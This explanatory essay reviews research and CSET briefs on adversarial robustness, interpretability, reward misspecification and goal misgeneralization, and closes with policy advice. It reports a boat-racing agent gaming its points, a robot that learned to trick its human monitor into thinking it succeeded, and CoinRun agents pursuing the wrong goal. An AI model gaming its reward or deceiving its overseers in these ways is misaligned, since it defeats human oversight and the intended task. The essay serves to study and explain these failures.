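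Adversarial images can influence people even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time to compare two almost identical versions of a picture and choose, say, the more cat-like one. People were slightly more likely than chance to pick the version that the networks scored higher, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels. But this was a faint preference between two pictures, whereas the networks' answers changed outright. The earlier *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and fell to near chance under tighter controls. People may be sensitive to some of the same changes as the networks, but those changes affect their judgments far less.

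### Who would bother with invisible changes?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on defences protects against an attacker who hardly exists. Its example is a pirate trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they want to see the fight and won't complain as long as it stays watchable.

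Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to do. At one extreme, the attacker starts with a given picture and can make only changes that nobody can detect. Most defence papers study this case. Other attackers can change a picture freely as long as its content survives, and others can make up any input that won't arouse suspicion. At the other extreme, the attacker can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues struggled to find a convincing real attack that required undetectable changes.

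Mądry and colleagues had already argued that resisting a precisely defined class of attacks is a stepping stone towards full resistance. This has some merit, because the pirate who can re-film a screen can usually make tiny digital changes as well, so a detector that fails against tiny changes is not secure against the pirate. The argument is weaker for an attacker who has to fool a camera with a poster and cannot control individual pixels. But success against tiny changes proves very little about resistance to other changes. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that most defences target a single type of attack, and an attacker can easily get round them by using another. The full range of possible changes is also hard to describe mathematically, and without such a description there is no min-max problem to solve.

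Language models make this difficulty worse. Chatbot users can submit almost any text, which puts them at the far end of Gilmer and colleagues' scale. No simple limit like 0.01 per pixel separates a harmless rewording from a different request, and people may disagree about whether the model's reply was a mistake. Greater ability has not solved the problem by itself. The 2023 forum post *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that attackers could beat even game-playing systems that were far better than any human, and warns that robustness may continue to lag behind ability.

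### Protecting the system around the model

In *Hacking AI*, a CSET primer from December 2020, Rudner and Toner's colleague Lohn was already pessimistic about fixing the model itself. Lohn wrote that defenders "appear to be losing" and that attackers could easily defeat the current techniques, though defences could still make attacks harder in some narrow cases. Lohn expected robustness to come mostly from system-level defences, meaning protection built around the model. The follow-me robot could have a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact, regardless of the steering network's output. A copyright detector could pass doubtful streams to a human reviewer.

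Elsayed and colleagues reached a similar idea by studying humans. They suggest that if even the brain turns out to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, researchers should perhaps put less effort into making models robust and more into building systems that stay secure even when they contain vulnerable models.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that most companies would probably harm themselves if they started by making their models robust, because robust training is expensive and the resulting models make more errors in everyday use, even when no one is attacking them. In a sample of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

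## How does robustness fit with interpretability and specification?

A company that cannot make its model robust might still use it safely if staff could see how it reaches its answers and predict where it will fail. In the interpretability brief, Rudner and Toner explain why this is difficult. They also give a legal reason for wanting interpretability. A job candidate who sues over discrimination, or a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit, expects someone to be able to explain the decision.

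### What people can read in a model

An older aircraft autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so an investigator can trace which rule led to which movement. A linear model is nearly as easy to follow. Rudner and Toner say that if the parameter for age is much higher than the one for schooling, the salary model treats age as the more important factor. But a factor's importance also depends on how much it varies. In the figures used earlier, a year of schooling adds $2,000 and a year of age only $1,000, but workers' ages may differ by 40 years and their schooling by perhaps 10, so age can move a prediction by $40,000 and schooling by only $20,000. This arithmetic is easy, but nobody can do the equivalent for a deep network.

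Rudner and Toner object to calling such a network a "black box", because researchers understand the mathematics and can look up every parameter. But they can't use those millions of numbers to explain, for example, why the model mistook a cat for a dog. So if a law only required companies to hand over their parameters, an inspector would learn very little from them.

Researchers have built tools to help, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer. For a German Shepherd, the map might highlight the muzzle. In one of the brief's examples, a model recognises a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. One common method of making these maps calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Attackers use the same calculation to work out how to alter an image. Feature visualisation instead produces pictures of what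 different parts of a network respond to: lines in the early layers, textures in the middle and objects towards the end.

These pictures can reveal a shortcut. The highlighted ocean suggests that the model might not recognise a sailboat on a trailer, but someone still has to test it on photos of boats on trailers. Rudner and Toner note that a saliency map doesn't show what would have led to a different answer, and that feature visualisation doesn't help an operator judge whether a system is likely to be accurate, fair or reliable. To judge this, people would also need to know how the data and the learning algorithm shaped the model, and whether slightly different training would have produced a different one.

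In the meantime, Rudner and Toner suggest using simpler models whenever possible. This is good advice for tasks like credit scoring, where a simple model may do nearly as well and a bank can see what it penalises. It helps little with image recognition, which they list among the problems that people solved only by using complex deep networks.

### Does anyone test the explanations?

In February 2025, CSET published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of research on recommendation systems, which suggest things like films or products and often give a reason. The reviewers found that researchers described "explainability" and "interpretability" in varying ways and did not clearly separate them. (Rudner and Toner had treated the two words as synonyms, while complaining about the field's loose vocabulary.)

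The reviewers also distinguished correctness, whether a system matches its researchers' specifications, from effectiveness, whether it works as intended in the real world. For a film service, a correctness test might check that the stated reason for a suggestion influenced it, while an effectiveness test might check whether viewers who read the reason choose better films. The papers focused heavily on correctness. According to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, 88 percent of them used case studies and 63 percent compared systems with one another, but only 19 percent surveyed people and 4 percent evaluated a system in operation.

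A much larger review found even less testing. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) started from more than 18,000 papers and looked at those that claimed to make AI explainable to people. Only 0.7 percent of those had tested the claim with people. The 0.7 and 19 percent figures differ too much for either to be treated as a general rate, and companies may run tests they don't publish. But both reviews suggest that developers could meet a rule requiring "explainable" AI with explanations that nobody has shown to help.

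### Saying what you want

A system could do the wrong job even if people understood it completely. In the specification brief, Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification that designers can easily confuse. The ideal specification is what the designers want, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula they write, which might reward keeping clear of other objects and penalise slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does.

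Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses one point per second and 50 points for missing the right spot. Carrying the mug carefully takes 20 seconds and loses 20 points, while flinging it onto the right spot takes 5 seconds and loses 5. The formula has no penalty for breaking the mug, so the learning algorithm favours flinging it.

Real systems have done much the same. In a racing video game that awarded points along the way, a system steering a boat learned to circle in a harbour, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, instead of finishing the race. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the resumes of people it had hired before. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned to favour candidates who resembled past hires, most of them men. It gave lower ratings to resumes with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".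 Amazon's engineers discovered this only after several months, and it is unclear how far the company used the tool. Rudner and Toner think that policymakers should worry more about slow and subtle failures that testing may not reveal than about failures like the boat's, which engineers usually catch before release.

They describe three remedies. In learning from demonstrations, a system copies what people do. This suits driving or household chores, but it doesn't work for tasks people can't perform. In learning from human feedback, people only have to judge the results. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of comparisons in which people picked the better of two videos. But people can misjudge what they see. Arnold and Toner mention a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

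The third remedy, inverse reward design, treats the formula as evidence about what the designers want. Suppose a delivery robot trained on bare floors comes to a wet carpet. An ordinary robot might drive across it, because its formula has no penalty for carpets. A robot using inverse reward design would treat the missing penalty as a possible oversight and go round. Rudner and Toner warn that existing methods are often costly or hard to use, and that none guarantees that a system will do what its designers intended.

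They also want systems to be "robust to potential errors or inaccuracies in the specification". Here "robust" means able to cope with designers' mistakes, whereas in the overview it means able to cope with unfamiliar settings. The two often overlap in practice, because a designer's mistake may do no harm until the system is in an unfamiliar setting, as happened when the robot encountered a carpet.

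### What kind of failure is the fish?

The series' example of a fish shown to a cat-and-dog classifier fits all three of its categories. It is a robustness failure because the classifier received an input unlike its training data and gave a wrong answer. It is also a specification failure. Rudner and Toner say that designers train a classifier to make few mistakes on a given set of pictures, as a proxy for classifying any picture correctly, and the fish shows that these two goals differ. If the operator sees only "cat, 95 percent" and cannot tell that the model is unreliable on this picture, it is an assurance failure too.

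All three descriptions can be true at once because robustness is about when the system fails, specification is about what its designers told it to do, and interpretability is about whether people could have noticed and stepped in.

Arnold and Toner's invented accidents overlap in the same way. In one, software that runs a utility's power stations causes a blackout by working the turbines too hard. They classify this as a specification problem because the software's objective leaves out wear and tear. But the blackout happens during an unprecedented heat wave, and in ordinary weather the omission might never have mattered. The categories are more useful for finding remedies than for sorting accidents. Here, the utility could train the software on extreme weather, add wear to the objective, or give engineers an alarm.

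### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a harder test of the division. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The player starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which matched what the researchers wanted.

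In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the system still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. It missed the coin less often than a player that couldn't see it would have. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that a similar advantage in its own experiment may have come just from avoiding hazards. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results.

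The experiment also supports the interpretability brief's warning about pictures. The system had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a map of what influenced them highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. The map was informative about the critic, but someone who saw it might wrongly conclude that the system was trying to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the system ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there.

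Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path that a system takes, τ: that the system is pursuing some goal, and that it is following a fixed routine without one. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where each side is the probability of that path under one explanation. They tried this in a small grid and reported the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. For a system that headed to where its target used to be, the figures were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without. For one that got stuck when its starting point moved, they were 72 and 69, so the routine was the better explanation. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

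The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a language model ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask for the values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question.

Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure", because the designers can get the specification right and the system can still fail in a new setting. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from misspecification by checking how the system scores on its own reward. A system with a badly specified reward, like the boat, scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, whereas the CoinRun system scored poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats misgeneralization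 and misspecification as separate problems, and cites Rudner and Toner for misspecification. Rudner and Toner allow for this distinction, since they note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm.

CoinRun fits better under robustness than specification, because the system's failure appeared only when the setting changed and more varied training largely fixed it. There is still a reasonable case for calling it a specification failure. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so the system had no way to tell which one the researchers meant. Rudner and Toner define specification as conveying to a system what its designers want, and by that definition the researchers failed. But the brief is mostly about choosing the right formula, and a better formula would not have helped here.

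The fit is still awkward, because being good at a task in new settings is part of the problem. Shah and colleagues tested an existing system that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. It got stuck when they flipped its view upside down, which did little harm to its score. When they swapped the guide for one that went in the wrong order, the system followed it capably and lost more and more points. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that the usual ways of improving performance in new settings may therefore not help a system with the wrong goal, or may make it worse. The CoinRun system, for example, would have done well on a test of whether it could survive unfamiliar levels.

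In the follow-up study, a different algorithm learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. But it continued learning on those levels, so the approach works only if designers can give a system some experience of the new setting.

### Advice for policymakers

Rudner and Toner end the specification brief with two questions to ask about any proposed use of machine learning: what is the system's objective, and what perverse behaviour could optimising for it encourage? Officials don't need technical training to ask these questions, which would have been useful for assessing Amazon's hiring tool. If the objective is to find people like those already hired, the obvious danger is that the tool will repeat the company's past preferences.

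The first two questions work less well on CoinRun. It is hard to see anything perverse in the objective of collecting the coin, so the official would probably approve the system. It would help to ask a third question, which is what else was always true in training when the system did well. The coin was always on the right, and that answer would point the official to the problem.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner address governments instead of somebody weighing up a single system. They recommend that the United States:

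- collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does in aviation, perhaps with confidentiality for companies or a duty to report some incidents
- fund safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI research
- develop standards and build a national testbed, with shared data and software for checking how safe and reliable systems are
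- work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same risks

Accident reports are especially valuable for failures like CoinRun's, because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. The proposal for standards should be paired with the 2025 explainability study's recommendation that governments invest in people who can judge whether an evaluation works, since a standard that checks only correctness could approve explanations that are no use to anyone.

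### "Narrow" systems and a billion users

Rudner and Toner ended the specification brief in December 2021 with its boldest judgment, that machine learning "will only be suited to narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until researchers make significant progress on conveying complex objectives and getting systems to pursue them reliably.

People did not wait to start using AI. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. Much of this use is neither narrow nor tightly prescribed.

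That doesn't refute Rudner and Toner, who didn't forecast that only narrow systems would catch on. On the same page, they expected companies to use machine learning for increasingly complex tasks and environments, and warned that specification problems might then start to cause trouble. Their claim was about what is safe, which can't be judged by the number of users. Whether researchers have since made enough progress is more relevant. Learning from human feedback, which the brief described as experimental, became a standard way to train chatbots and made them much better at following ordinary requests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, as an open scientific problem.

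The judgment is too simple even as a claim about safety, because the breadth of a task is a poor guide to its danger. A chatbot that drafts letters on any subject has a broad task, but its user can read each letter before sending it. One of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical systems has a narrow task, which is to determine when a chemical plant can safely open its exhaust vents. After a windstorm damages its sensors, it keeps reporting that the vents are safe to open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the centre of Cleveland.
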